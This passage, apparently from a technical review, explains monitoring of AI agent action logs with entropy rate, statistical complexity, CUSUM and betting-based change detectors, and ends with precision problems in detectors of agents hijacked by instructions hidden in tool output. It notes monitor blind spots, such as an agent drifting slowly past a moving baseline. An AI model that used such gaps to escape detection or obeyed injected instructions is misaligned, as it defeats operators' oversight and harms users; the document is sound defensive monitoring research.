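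The same thing could happen with an agent that handles two kinds of task. Suppose it chooses every action independently, but reads more often in research sessions and edits more often in repair sessions. Recent actions indicate which kind of session is under way, so they help predict the next action. An operator could find about 1 bit of memory in the combined log even though the order of actions within each session is random. Shuffling actions within sessions would reveal this, because the estimate would stay roughly the same. Shuffling the whole log is a much weaker check, because any agent that reliably tests after an edit would pass it.

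Kimpson and O'Leary suggest a rough minimum of 200 waiting times. In simulations with four symbols and at least that many waiting times, their test detected a clearly structured process in 64 to 80% of cases. The false-positive rate averaged 5%. This minimum is for detecting memory of any kind, and measuring a change in C would take much more data.

### Automata fitted to agent traces

The states in Cho and colleagues' automata have a different meaning from those in the machines that CSSR produces, although the automata look similar. The method first builds a prefix tree, in which each distinct beginning of a session is a state. For the coding session SSETSET from the background section, the tree has eight states, including the empty start. The method then merges states that the agent reaches by the same action, which leaves four: start, search, edit and test. Finally, it removes any transition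 that occurs only once in the data, unless that transition is the only way out of a state.

The number of states therefore depends only on the alphabet. Cho and colleagues found the same number in all five random splits of their data, but the construction guarantees this whenever every action appears in each split, so the agreement is not evidence that the agent's memory is stable.

The entropy of these states contains no information about memory. The agent is in state a exactly when its last action was a. In a long stream, the share of time in state a is therefore p(a), the frequency of that action, and the entropy of the states is

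−Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) = H(1).

This is just the action entropy. The start state doesn't change the result if the stream has a marker between sessions, because the marker is then one of the symbols. Four simple agents show how far H(1) can be from C, with all values in bits:

| Agent | h | C | Entropy of last-action states, H(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy agent | 0.667 | 0.918 | 1.585 |
| Random choice among three actions | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
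| Loop: read, edit, test | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Loop: read, read, edit | 0 | 1.585 | 0.918 |

The first three agents have the same H(1) but very different values of C. H(1) overestimates C for the toy agent and the random agent. It underestimates C for the read, read, edit loop, where the last action doesn't always show the agent's place in the loop.

The transitions do contain some information about order. Cho and colleagues found that the automaton's predictions came within 0.0009 bits of those from a model that uses only the previous symbol, on all twelve datasets. An operator can therefore use the automaton to get H(1) and h(2), the latter being the uncertainty about the next symbol given the previous one. Combining all histories that end in the same action also gives each state more data, which they use to predict failures.

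They compared their automata with two older methods that also start from a prefix tree. Alergia merges states if a statistical test finds their next-symbol frequencies compatible. RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) relies on examples of forbidden sequences to decide which states must stay separate, but agent logs contain only sequences that happened. The table shows the number of states for six of the datasets:

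| Dataset | Traces | Last-action automaton | Alergia | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 500 | 8 | 8 | 476 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 500 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 |
| tau2-bench (telecom support) | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone navigation) | 7,735 | 7 | 24 | 21,255 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 382 |

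RPNI's state counts are large mostly because it merged very few states. Without forbidden sequences, it keeps most of the prefix tree, and on most datasets it also reached a 120-second time limit. The counts reflect how many different sessions the log contains, so they are not estimates of an agent's memory.

Alergia is the closest of the three to a causal-state method because it separates histories that give different predictions for the next symbol. Cho and colleagues treat its extra states as a disadvantage because they want a small automaton with plenty of data per state. The extra states could help in estimating C, since two histories with the same last action but different predictions belong to different causal states. But Alergia's test also detects smaller differences as data accumulate. Alergia produces more states than the last-action automaton mainly on the larger datasets, so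 the extra states may partly reflect sample size.

Alergia can also keep states separate unnecessarily. It was run in a mode that fits Markov chains, where each state normally has the label of one action. With such labels, it could not merge the toy agent's reads and tests, even though both lead to the same predictions. The number of states is also a poor guide to C without their probabilities. With 149 states, C could be anywhere from nearly zero, if the agent spent almost all its time in one of them, to 7.2 bits, if it used them all equally.

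## Reading the complexity-entropy plane

A complexity-entropy plane plots each process as one point, with the entropy rate h on the horizontal axis and either excess entropy E or statistical complexity C on the vertical axis. Crutchfield and Young introduced the diagram in 1989. An operator might hope that a working agent stays in one area of the plane and that a failing agent leaves that area in a recognisable direction.

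The toy agent's position on the plane depends on whether the vertical axis is E or C. In the golden mean coding, which merges reads with tests, its height is 0.252 bits with E and 0.918 bits with C.

### The shape of the plane

Block entropy approaches a line with slope h and intercept E, so neither quantity determines the other in general, as Feldman and colleagues point out.

With k symbols, h is at most log₂ k, and only an agent that chooses all k symbols independently and equally often reaches that value. Its E and C are both zero, so the right-hand edge of the plane contains a single point. The left-hand edge, where h is zero, contains the fixed loops. A loop of p steps is at height log₂ p, so this edge has no upper limit.

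Between the edges, short memory limits E. If the next action depends only on the last R actions, then

E = H(R) − Rh ≤ R(log₂ k − h),

because the block entropy H(R) is largest when all strings of R symbols are equally common. For an agent with four tools and a memory of one action, the limit is a line that slopes from E = 2 at the left edge to E = 0 at the right. C can stay high almost all the way to the right. The agent that switches between reading and editing with probability 0.49 has an h of 0.9997 and a C of 1 bit, while the same agent with probability 0.50 is at (1, 0).

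### Typical behaviours as points

Consider an agent with four tools: search, read, edit and test. In its normal workflow it always reads after a search and always tests after an edit. After a read or a test, it searches or edits with equal chance. Half of its steps are therefore free choices worth 1 bit each, so h is 0.5 bits. It has three causal states, with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so C is 1.5 bits. The table compares this workflow with other ways the agent could behave:

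| Behaviour | h | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one call | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between edit and test | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats a loop of all four tools | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Follows the workflow | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Follows the workflow but picks a tool at random in 20% of steps | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Always picks a tool at random | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last four behaviours use all four tools equally often, so each has an action entropy of 2 bits. Arigbabu warns that high action entropy can reflect either useful exploration or instability. The plane can at least separate an agent that follows a workflow from one that picks tools at random.

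For these agents, though, the next action depends only on the last one, so E is the action entropy minus h. An operator who already tracks both learns something new from E only if an agent's next action also depends on earlier ones.

If the agent gets stuck, its point moves to the left edge and can also move up or down. Repeating one call lowers its complexity from 1.5 bits to zero, but a loop of four steps raises it to 2 bits, and a loop of 16 steps to 4 bits. An alarm triggered only by a fall in complexity would miss the longer loops.

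If the agent starts to thrash, choosing tools with less and less regard for what it has just done, h rises. On a plot of E, the point moves down and to the right. On a plot of C, it moves right but stays at 1.5 bits, because the three causal states still give different predictions, however small the differences become. C drops to zero only when the choices are completely random. In a finite log, the estimate of C would drop earlier, once the differences were too small for the statistical tests to detect.

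These movements can be read this way only if the log contains one kind of behaviour. Suppose half the log comes from the normal workflow and half from long stretches in which the agent repeats the same test. The entropy rate is the average of the two halves, 0.25 bits. But E is about 1.75 bits, higher than in either half, because the average is 0.75 bits and the recent past also shows whether the agent is stuck, which adds 1 bit. The point therefore moves up and to the left, as if the agent had settled into a longer routine, although the stuck stretches on their own would be at (0, 0). Shorter windows that separate the two kinds of behaviour would avoid this problem.

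### Where real agents fall

Cho and colleagues did not calculate excess entropy, but their conditional entropies are enough for a rough estimate. The formula is

E(L) = H(L) − L·h(L),

where H(L) is the sum of h(1) to h(L). For the SWE-agent traces, H(4) is 2.16 + 1.06 + 0.80 + 0.79 = 4.81 bits. Subtracting 4 × 0.79 leaves 1.65 bits. With exact entropies, short blocks can only underestimate E, so this figure is a rough lower bound for both E and C.

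The table gives the results of this calculation for all three datasets. The last two columns replace h(4) with the cross-entropy of the model with seven symbols of context.

| Traces | h(4) | E | Cross-entropy | E using cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.79 | 1.65 | 0.69 | 2.05 |
| SWE-smith | 0.55 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.87 |
| Mind2Web | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The Mind2Web position is the least reliable, because of the rise in its conditional entropies noted earlier.

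The formula for E subtracts h four times, so any error in h has four times the effect on E. For SWE-agent, switching to the LSTM, a better predictor, would lower the estimate of h to 0.507 bits and move the same traces from (0.79, 1.65) to (0.51, 2.78) bits. The point would also move this way if the agent became more repetitive, so an operator should use the same estimator throughout.

Changing the symbols can produce the opposite movement. If the operator removed the user messages that alternate with the agent's actions in the SWE-agent traces, h per symbol would double to about 1.58 bits. E would fall to about 0.65 bits without the 1 bit that comes from turn-taking. The agent would seem to have started thrashing, although only the logging had changed.

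### No universal curve

In 2008, Feldman and colleagues plotted h and E for several families of mathematical models and found no universal curve. The diagrams did not have similar shapes either. They were testing an earlier hope among researchers that complexity would depend on entropy in the same way in every system, perhaps with a peak at the "edge of chaos" between order and randomness.

The logistic map and the tent map are simple equations that can produce chaotic behaviour. The logistic map has many values of E for a given h, but the tent map appears to have only one. Plotting 100,000 random settings of a model of magnetic spins in a row produced a figure that the paper compares to a bat's cape. Its tips are at h = 0, where the spins repeat a pattern of one to four steps.

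The paper also plotted 100,000 randomly chosen Markov chains with two symbols and a memory of two. The spin model is a special case of these chains, yet the two diagrams look very different. The shape of a diagram therefore depends on how the researcher samples the processes as well as on which processes are possible. The points plotted for one company's agents could likewise reflect the tasks the company happens to give them.

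Randomness and structure can also both be high. Feldman and colleagues examined more than 36,000 ε-machines with up to five states, and some of them move through a fixed cycle while making random choices along the way. An agent could similarly go through five stages in order and choose randomly between two tools at three of them. If its place in the cycle can still be inferred from the log, h is 0.6 bits and E is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A fixed five-step loop has the same E, so the random choices don't reduce the agent's structure.

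No area of the plane is therefore healthy or unhealthy for all agents. Dividing h by its maximum does not make it comparable across systems. h(4) is about 17% of the maximum for both SWE-agent, which has 24 symbols, and SWE-smith, which has nine, but adding a few tools that an agent hardly ever uses would lower this percentage without a real change in behaviour. It makes more sense to compare an agent with its own past, using the same symbols, estimator and amount of data.

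Plotting simpler measures can create patterns that come from the measures themselves. Earlier studies of cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a local rule, reported a sharp transition at a critical level of entropy. Feldman and colleagues found no such transition. They attribute the earlier result partly to how those studies sampled the rules, and partly to their use of single-cell entropy and the mutual information between pairs of cells. The equivalent for agents would be to plot the mutual information between successive actions against action entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed action entropy, so the points would lie within a triangle whatever the agents did.

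### A different plane with a similar name

Elsewhere in the literature, "complexity-entropy plane" means a plot of Jensen–Shannon complexity against permutation entropy. *Causality and the Entropy-Complexity Plane* (Rosso, Carpi and colleagues, 2011) uses this plot to distinguish chaotic signals from random noise. Neither axis measures h, E or C.

The method starts with a series of numbers, such as the time each tool call takes. It replaces every run of D successive values with their order from smallest to largest, called an ordinal pattern. There are D! possible patterns, which means two for D = 2 (a rise or a fall) and six for D = 3. Permutation entropy is the Shannon entropy of the pattern frequencies, divided by log₂ D! so that it lies between 0 and 1.

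The vertical axis multiplies this entropy by a measure of how far the pattern frequencies are from being equal. If P is the observed distribution, U is the uniform distribution and S is Shannon entropy, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

J = S((P + U)/2) − S(P)/2 − S(U)/2.

The complexity is the permutation entropy times J/J_max, where J_max is the largest possible value of the divergence J. Suppose seven tool calls take 2, 5, 3, 8, 9, 4 and 6 seconds. With D = 2 there are four rises and two falls, so the permutation entropy is 0.918 and the complexity is 0.061.

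A predictable loop can look quite random on this plane, because permutation entropy measures how varied the patterns are, not whether one pattern predicts the next. If calls repeatedly take 1, 3, 2 and 4 seconds, in that order, four of the six patterns for D = 3 occur equally often, giving a permutation entropy of 0.77 and a complexity of 0.23. On the plane of h and C, the same loop is at (0, 2).

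The method also requires values with a natural order, which latencies and token counts have but tool names do not. Suppose an operator ranks tools alphabetically and the agent repeats the loop edit, read, search, test. With D = 2, there are three rises for every fall, and the point is at (0.81, 0.13). If a developer renames the read tool "view", the agent still repeats the same loop, but rises and falls become equally common and the point moves to (1, 0), the position of a random sequence.

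Even with numerical data, equal values can be a problem. *ordpy*, a software package for these methods (Pessa and Ribeiro, 2021), keeps tied values in the order in which they occur. Another option is to break ties by adding a little random noise. If an agent is stuck on a call that always times out after exactly 30 seconds, keeping the original order makes every pattern the same and puts the agent at (0, 0), while adding noise makes the patterns random and puts it at (1, 0). An operator who plots rounded latencies needs to know which rule the software uses.

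Pessa and Ribeiro recommend a log much longer than D! and mention a looser rule of at least 5 × D! values. Under that rule, a 50-step session is enough for D = 3 and a log of 10,000 events is enough for D = 6.

### The dispute over LMC complexity

Jensen–Shannon complexity descends from LMC complexity, which López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet proposed as the product of entropy and squared distance from the uniform distribution. LMC complexity is zero for both perfect order and complete randomness. Feldman and Crutchfield argue in *Measures of Statistical Complexity* that a measure of structure needs more than these two properties to be useful.

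One objection to LMC complexity is that it depends on block length. A measure of structure should be zero for independent choices between two symbols, such as those of an agent that searches 90% of the time and otherwise edits, regardless of what it did before. But this agent's LMC complexity is 0.15 for single actions, 0.81 for blocks of six and 0.04 for blocks of 30. The measure also provably goes to zero as block length increases for a large class of Markov chains, including many with real structure.

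Feldman and Crutchfield then try to fix the measure by replacing the squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. For two symbols and long blocks, the new measure is proportional to h(1 − h), so plotting it against h would give the same curve for every agent. It would also be zero for fixed loops of any length.

In *Defining Complexity*, Perakh partly defends the measure, though he says he is no champion of it. He doubts that a complexity measure must grow in proportion to the size of the system, and thinks its usefulness can be judged only by applying it to specific problems. He also suggests that a different divergence might repair the measure without reducing it to a function of entropy.

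Jensen–Shannon complexity avoids that last problem because, as Rosso and colleagues stress, it can take a range of values at the same permutation entropy. Perakh is right that a measure can be useful in practice without a clean interpretation, and an operator could test this one on past failures. But it doesn't measure how much memory an agent's behaviour requires. In the latency loop above, a predictor needs 2 bits to keep track of its place, and the complexity of 0.23 has no direct relation to that number.

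### Anaesthetised flies and Twitter users

The best evidence that statistical complexity can track a change of state comes from fruit flies. For *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (2019), Muñoz, Leung and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 13 flies, each for 18 seconds awake and 18 seconds under anaesthesia. Each recording had 15 channels, sampled 1,000 times per second. They coded each value as 1 if it was above the recording's median and 0 otherwise, then estimated C with CSSR, using histories of 2 to 11 symbols.

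On average, C was higher when the flies were awake, and the difference grew with longer histories. In one channel of one fly, with histories of three symbols, C was 2.96 bits awake and 1.88 bits under anaesthesia. The researchers split each recording at its own median, which made zeros and ones about equally common in both states, so counting the symbols would not reveal the difference, which must come from their order.

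But the result depends heavily on history length. With histories of two symbols, C was higher under anaesthesia. Across all lengths and channels, there was no significant overall difference between the two states (p = 0.645), but the effect of anaesthesia varied with history length (p = 0.0001). At longer lengths, only some channels showed a significant difference, and the tests of individual channels were not corrected for multiple comparisons. C also kept rising up to the longest histories, so none of the values is a settled estimate of the true complexity.

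An agent monitor would have to look for such an effect in shorter histories. With two symbols and 18,000 observations, Muñoz and colleagues could use histories of 11 symbols. With 24 symbols and the same amount of data, the cautious limit from the previous section is about three. If an agent's failures showed up only in longer histories, the operator could miss them or even see C move in the wrong direction.

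In *Predictability of User Behavior in Social Media*, Darmon, Sylvester and colleagues (2013) applied CSSR to 3,000 active Twitter users over 49 days. They recorded whether each user tweeted in each ten-minute window between 7 am and 10 pm. The study compares users with each other and does not follow a known change in any one user.

Most users had simple models. CSSR found one state for 12.8% of users, meaning no detectable memory, and two states, active and passive, for 58.8%. In the two-state model, a user is in the active state if they tweeted in the last window and in the passive state otherwise. C therefore equals the entropy of the tweet frequency and adds nothing to a simple count of windows with tweets. A user who tweets in 10% of windows has a C of 0.47 bits, however strongly the tweets cluster.

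Darmon and colleagues also compared the causal-state models with a neural network that predicts from a user's recent behaviour. C averaged 3.99 bits for the 20 users where the causal-state model had the largest advantage, and 2.72 bits for the 20 where the network had the largest advantage. The first group mostly had highly regular habits.

Their result on entropy rates is more relevant to monitoring. They trained the models on the first 45 days and tested them on the last four. The causal-state models did best relative to the network when a user's entropy rate was similar in the two periods, and worst when it had changed a lot. A shift in h may be a sign that an old model of behaviour no longer fits. But the test period had only 384 windows per user, so some of the apparent shifts were probably estimation errors.

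Neither C nor h reflects what a user is responding to. *Computational landscape of user behavior on social media* (Darmon, Rand and Girvan, 2019) fits four kinds of model to 44 weeks of data on 15,000 users. One depends only on the time of day and the day of the week, and another is the ordinary ε-machine. The other two are ε-transducers, which use the times when other people mentioned the user, either alone or together with the user's own past tweets. In the combined version, each state groups histories of mentions and tweets that lead to the same predictions. An operator could build a similar combined model of an agent, with users' requests or tool results as the input, but it would need more data because each history would include both inputs and actions.

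## From a shifted reading to an alarm

An estimate of the entropy rate h changes from week to week even if the agent behaves as before, so a monitor needs a rule to decide which changes to report. The simplest rule compares a recent stretch of the log with an earlier one that the operator trusts, and raises an alarm if the two estimates differ by more than a threshold.

### Windows and error bars

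The trusted stretch is the baseline, and the recent stretch is usually a sliding window, such as the last 1,000 steps. The toy agent's only uncertainty is the 1 bit after each read or test, so the estimate of h is close to the share of steps that follow one of these actions. Over n steps, this share has a standard error of √(2/(27n)), or about 0.27/√n.

Suppose the toy agent starts to edit more often. After a read or a test, it used to edit half the time. If it now edits 55% of the time, h falls from 0.667 to 0.641 bits, and if it edits 70% of the time, h falls to 0.518 bits. The table shows how many steps pass before a typical reading is three standard errors below the baseline:

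| Window (steps) | Standard error of h | Delay, edits rise to 55% | Delay, edits rise to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | Never | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.0086 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 10,000 | 0.0027 | 3,500 | 970 |

The shortest window detects the large change quickly but misses the small one, which moves the reading by only one standard error. The longest window detects both changes, but late, because it still contains mostly old behaviour when a change begins.

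If the estimates followed a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard errors in either direction would give a false alarm in 1 of 370 separate windows. The toy agent's estimates lean towards low values, so the true rate at 1,000 steps is closer to 1 in 200. It is safer to compute the reading in many healthy windows and choose a threshold that very few of them cross.

The formula for the standard error is derived from the toy agent's rule, and an operator doesn't know the rule a real agent follows. The operator can instead draw whole sessions at random from the window, allowing repeats, until there are as many as the window contains, then recompute h, and repeat this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 values of h estimates the standard error. Their average is less useful because the repeated sessions leave each resampled log with fewer different strings, which lowers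 a plug-in estimate.

Sessions are the right unit because steps within a session resemble each other. Suppose half of an agent's sessions are simple tasks with 0.5 bits per step and half are harder tasks with 0.9 bits per step. In a window of 20 sessions with 50 steps each, the random mix of tasks alone gives a standard error of 0.2/√20 = 0.045 bits. That is five times the toy agent's error for the same number of steps, and only adding more sessions would reduce it.

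The same procedure gives error bars for statistical complexity C, but they can be too wide to be useful. For radio bursts, Kimpson and O'Leary found intervals from 0 to about 1.6 bits.

The operator must also decide whether the baseline stays fixed or moves forward with the log. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows in simulations that a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while a moving one can miss an agent that turns malicious slowly enough.

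### Checking after every step

Checking more often produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 20 independent windows. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on a judge, a language model that scores the output of another AI product. A common way to check a judge is to compare its scores with human labels over a rolling window and repeat a 5% test whenever a new score arrives. This method raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

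The classical method for continuous checking is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces it to a proposal by Page in 1954. CUSUM has no fixed window. The operator specifies the baseline probabilities p and the probabilities q that would hold after a change. Each new action x then updates a score W, which starts at zero and can never fall below it:

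W_new = max(0, W_old + log₂(q(x)/p(x))).

Suppose the operator of the toy agent wants to detect the rise to 70% edits. After a read or a test, an edit adds log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.49 bits to the score and a read subtracts 0.74 bits. A test adds nothing, because a test always follows an edit under both rules. Over the earlier stretch RRETETRETRRRET, the score reaches 0.97 bits at the second edit, returns to zero at the tenth symbol and ends at 0.49 bits.

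While the agent follows its old rule, the updates average −0.084 bits per step, so the score stays near zero. After the change, they average +0.070 bits, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the new behaviour from the old. The delay before an alarm is therefore roughly the threshold divided by D.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average number of steps before an alarm if nothing changes. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that a threshold of log₂(1/α) keeps the average run length at 1/α or more, with a delay of about log₂(1/α)/D. When false alarms must be very rare, no method with the same average run length has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. Under some conditions, these results also hold for sequences with memory if p and q are probabilities given the past.

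For an average run length of at least 10,000 steps, the threshold is 13.3 bits. The delay is then about 190 steps for the rise to 70% edits, and about 2,900 steps for a CUSUM designed to detect the rise to 55%. This threshold is cautious. In the 70% case, the toy agent would run for well over 100,000 steps between false alarms, so the operator could lower the threshold and detect the change sooner.

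Simulation can estimate how often a detector raises false alarms. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) generates a million steps from the baseline process, resets the detector after each alarm and averages the intervals between alarms. An operator could do the same with a Markov chain fitted to the agent's log, but the estimate would be only as good as the fit.

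A delay of a few hundred steps may be acceptable for a lasting change, such as a faulty model update, but it is too long for a failure within one session. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to the errors of a model that predicts an agent's next step from its outputs, tool use and token uncertainty. The threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy validation runs. CUSUM's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than a simpler memoryless monitor's when at least nine steps remained after the failure began, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer remained. In an external collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure.

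Dubey's monitor also needed a new baseline for each model. When calibrated on Qwen 2.5 7B, it ranked runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matched tasks no better than chance and flagged 75% of the healthy ones. Recalibrating it on Llama's own runs raised its AUROC from 0.527 to 0.885. An operator who replaces an agent's model should therefore expect to collect a new baseline before trusting the alarm again.

### Tests based on betting

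A newer family of tests measures evidence as winnings in a game. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each action, divides it among the possible next actions in proportions q. If action x occurs, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by q(x)/p(x). Under the baseline, the average multiplier is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1,

so no strategy can expect to make money while the agent behaves as before. If the bettor nevertheless becomes rich, the baseline is probably wrong.

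*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to stop failing agent sessions early. If the operator knows the baseline probabilities exactly and the agent follows them, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of the bettor's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every action and stop at any time. The bettor can also revise q during the session, provided each bet depends only on past actions.

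A bettor who starts long before the change may have almost nothing left when it comes. With the fixed bet on 70% edits, a bettor on the unchanged toy agent would typically have about 2⁻⁸⁴ units left after 1,000 steps. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor with one unit at every step and adding up everyone's wealth. If L is the latest multiplier, the total M follows the rule

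M_new = L × (M_old + 1).

Raising the alarm when M ≥ 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. Under the baseline, each bettor expects to have at most the initial unit, so the expected total at the alarm is at most the expected number of steps until then. The total at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the expected number of steps is too.

This guarantee still permits many false alarms over a long deployment. If the average run length is 10,000 steps, an agent that takes 10,000 steps a day could trigger one false alarm a day. Shin and colleagues' method can also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, by giving later bettors smaller stakes so that all the stakes add up to at most one unit. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter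 control often lengthens the delay.

Betting also works when the operator has no full model of the baseline. Shin and colleagues detected the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement in the 2014–15 basketball season by monitoring the points difference in each game. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the average before the change was −1 or lower. An operator could give each session a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of surprising actions, and bet that the average score has risen. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes such detectors as the first that provably control the run length for many problems of this kind.

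In Li's experiments, a betting test detected a real change in the judge's version in all 60 runs. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, kept its false-alarm rate low but caught the change only 8% of the time.

The bets are exactly fair only if the operator knows the baseline. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimate the baseline from a calibration set of normal examples. Their guarantee holds in the limit of a large calibration set, but 30 examples were enough in their tests. The method assumes independent observations, so an operator should apply it to whole sessions instead of single actions.

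Sadhuka and colleagues also have to estimate the probabilities, so their guarantee comes from a calibration set rather than Ville's inequality. They record the highest score in each successful session and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. An operator needs at least 59 successful sessions in the calibration set to be 95% confident that at most 5% of future successful sessions will trigger an alarm. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299.

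### Cross-entropy under the baseline model

The main alternative to monitoring h or C is to keep a model of the old behaviour and measure its cross-entropy on new actions. As with any predictive model, the cross-entropy is the true uncertainty given the past plus the divergence D, the cost of using the wrong probabilities. Here the model still uses the old probabilities p, while the agent follows new ones, q. If π(s) is how often each past s now occurs, the divergence is

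D = Σ π(s) q(x|s) log₂(q(x|s)/p(x|s)),

where the sum runs over all pasts s and next actions x. If the pasts contain everything that helps prediction, the true uncertainty is the entropy rate of the new behaviour, so

cross-entropy = h_new + D.

If an agent takes an action that had a baseline probability of zero, the cross-entropy becomes infinite. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent traces, avoids this by adding one to every transition count before computing probabilities. For example, a baseline log of 10,000 steps from the toy agent contains about 3,333 edits, each followed by a test. Adding one to the count for each of the three possible next actions makes the probability of a read after an edit 1/3,336, so a single such read contributes 11.7 bits of surprise.

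The table shows four changes to the toy agent, with all values in bits per symbol:

| Behaviour | h | D | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Edits 70% of the time after a read or test | 0.518 | 0.070 | 0.588 |
| Edits 30% of the time after a read or test | 0.678 | 0.091 | 0.769 |
| Reads instead of testing after 10% of edits | 0.823 | 0.234 | 1.057 |
| Repeats read, edit, test forever | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

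Cross-entropy is much better than h at revealing the drop to 30% edits. Over 1,000 steps, h moves by only 1.3 standard errors, while cross-entropy moves by about 12. Some other changes leave h unchanged, so only D could reveal them.

But cross-entropy can also fall after a change, as it does when edits rise to 70%. An alarm that responds only to higher cross-entropy would miss this change and the fixed loop, where the fall in h exactly cancels the rise in D. An operator who monitors both quantities can subtract h from cross-entropy to estimate D, which is zero only if the new behaviour matches the baseline model.

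### Likelihood tests and summaries

CUSUM and the betting tests above use the likelihood ratio, the product of q/p over all observed actions. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Xie and colleagues review, no test between two fully specified alternatives misses fewer changes than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-alarm rate. A threshold on h or C uses the same log, so it cannot do better, and it usually does worse because it discards information. With 30% edits, the log-likelihood ratio grows by an average of 91 bits over 1,000 steps, while h barely changes.

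Sadhuka and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous checking. If the failing behaviour is known, the likelihood ratio accumulates evidence faster on average than any other valid bet.

But an operator rarely knows how an agent will fail. A CUSUM tuned for 70% edits would usually stay near zero if the share fell to 30%. One solution is to fit q to the recent actions. Another is to average the likelihood ratio over many possible changes. Xie and colleagues note that neither method generally has a simple step-by-step update, so the first often uses a limited window. Shin and colleagues add that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know.

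Fitting q to recent actions also takes data. The fitted model matches some of the window's random variation, so the estimate of D is above zero even if nothing has changed. For the toy agent this excess averages only 0.0014 bits over 1,000 steps, but it grows with the number of transition probabilities. With a large alphabet, h may be easier to estimate than the full set of changes, which helps most if the operator is mainly worried about a loop or random thrashing.

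Zhou and colleagues describe a related trade-off. A narrow measure is sensitive to the change its designer expected but may miss others, while a broad measure covers more changes but is less sensitive to them. In tests on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes, monitors that learned their measure from incoming data detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed one. Entropy rate and statistical complexity are fixed measures, so little or no change in either does not prove that an agent's behaviour is stable.

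The summaries h and C are more useful than D for comparing agents. D measures the distance from one baseline, and two agents at the same distance may have changed in opposite ways. An operator who estimates h and C with the same symbols and settings can see which of several agents is least predictable without choosing one as the reference. An operator can therefore reasonably use a likelihood test for the alarm, and then h and C to help describe what changed.

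### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is

precision = rate × detected / (rate × detected + (1 − rate) × false),

where "rate" is the share of sessions with a real failure, "detected" is the share of those that trigger an alarm, and "false" is the share of healthy sessions that do. A detector that catches 80% of failures and flags 1% of healthy sessions has a precision of 62% if 2% of sessions fail. If only 0.1% fail, its precision is 7%.

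*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines this problem for agents that follow instructions hidden in a tool's output, such as a web page that tells the agent to send money to an attacker. It first audits eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents, including TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied this share. Only four evaluations reported a measure that does not depend on a single threshold, and six did not test on a second benchmark or source.

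Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests, mainly on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions. They fixed the trained detectors' thresholds on training data and calculated what would happen if 2% of sessions were hijacked:

| Detector and its input | AUROC | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, general behaviour | 0.830 | 0.054 | 294 |
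| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Neural network, behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Logistic regression, full text | 0.999 | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.054 | 324 |

AlignmentCheck uses a language model with a released prompt to judge whether each action serves the user's request. All figures in its rows except AUROC use its own decision rule.

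The detector in the second row has a respectable AUROC, but most of its alerts are false. Of 1,000 sessions, 20 are hijacked, and the detector flags about 15 of them. It also flags 19% of the other 980, adding 188 false alerts. If only 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.004.

Precision also depends on the type of healthy session. A quarter of the healthy test sessions were "hard negatives", which are difficult to distinguish from attacks. The second detector's precision would be 0.117 if all the healthy sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives.

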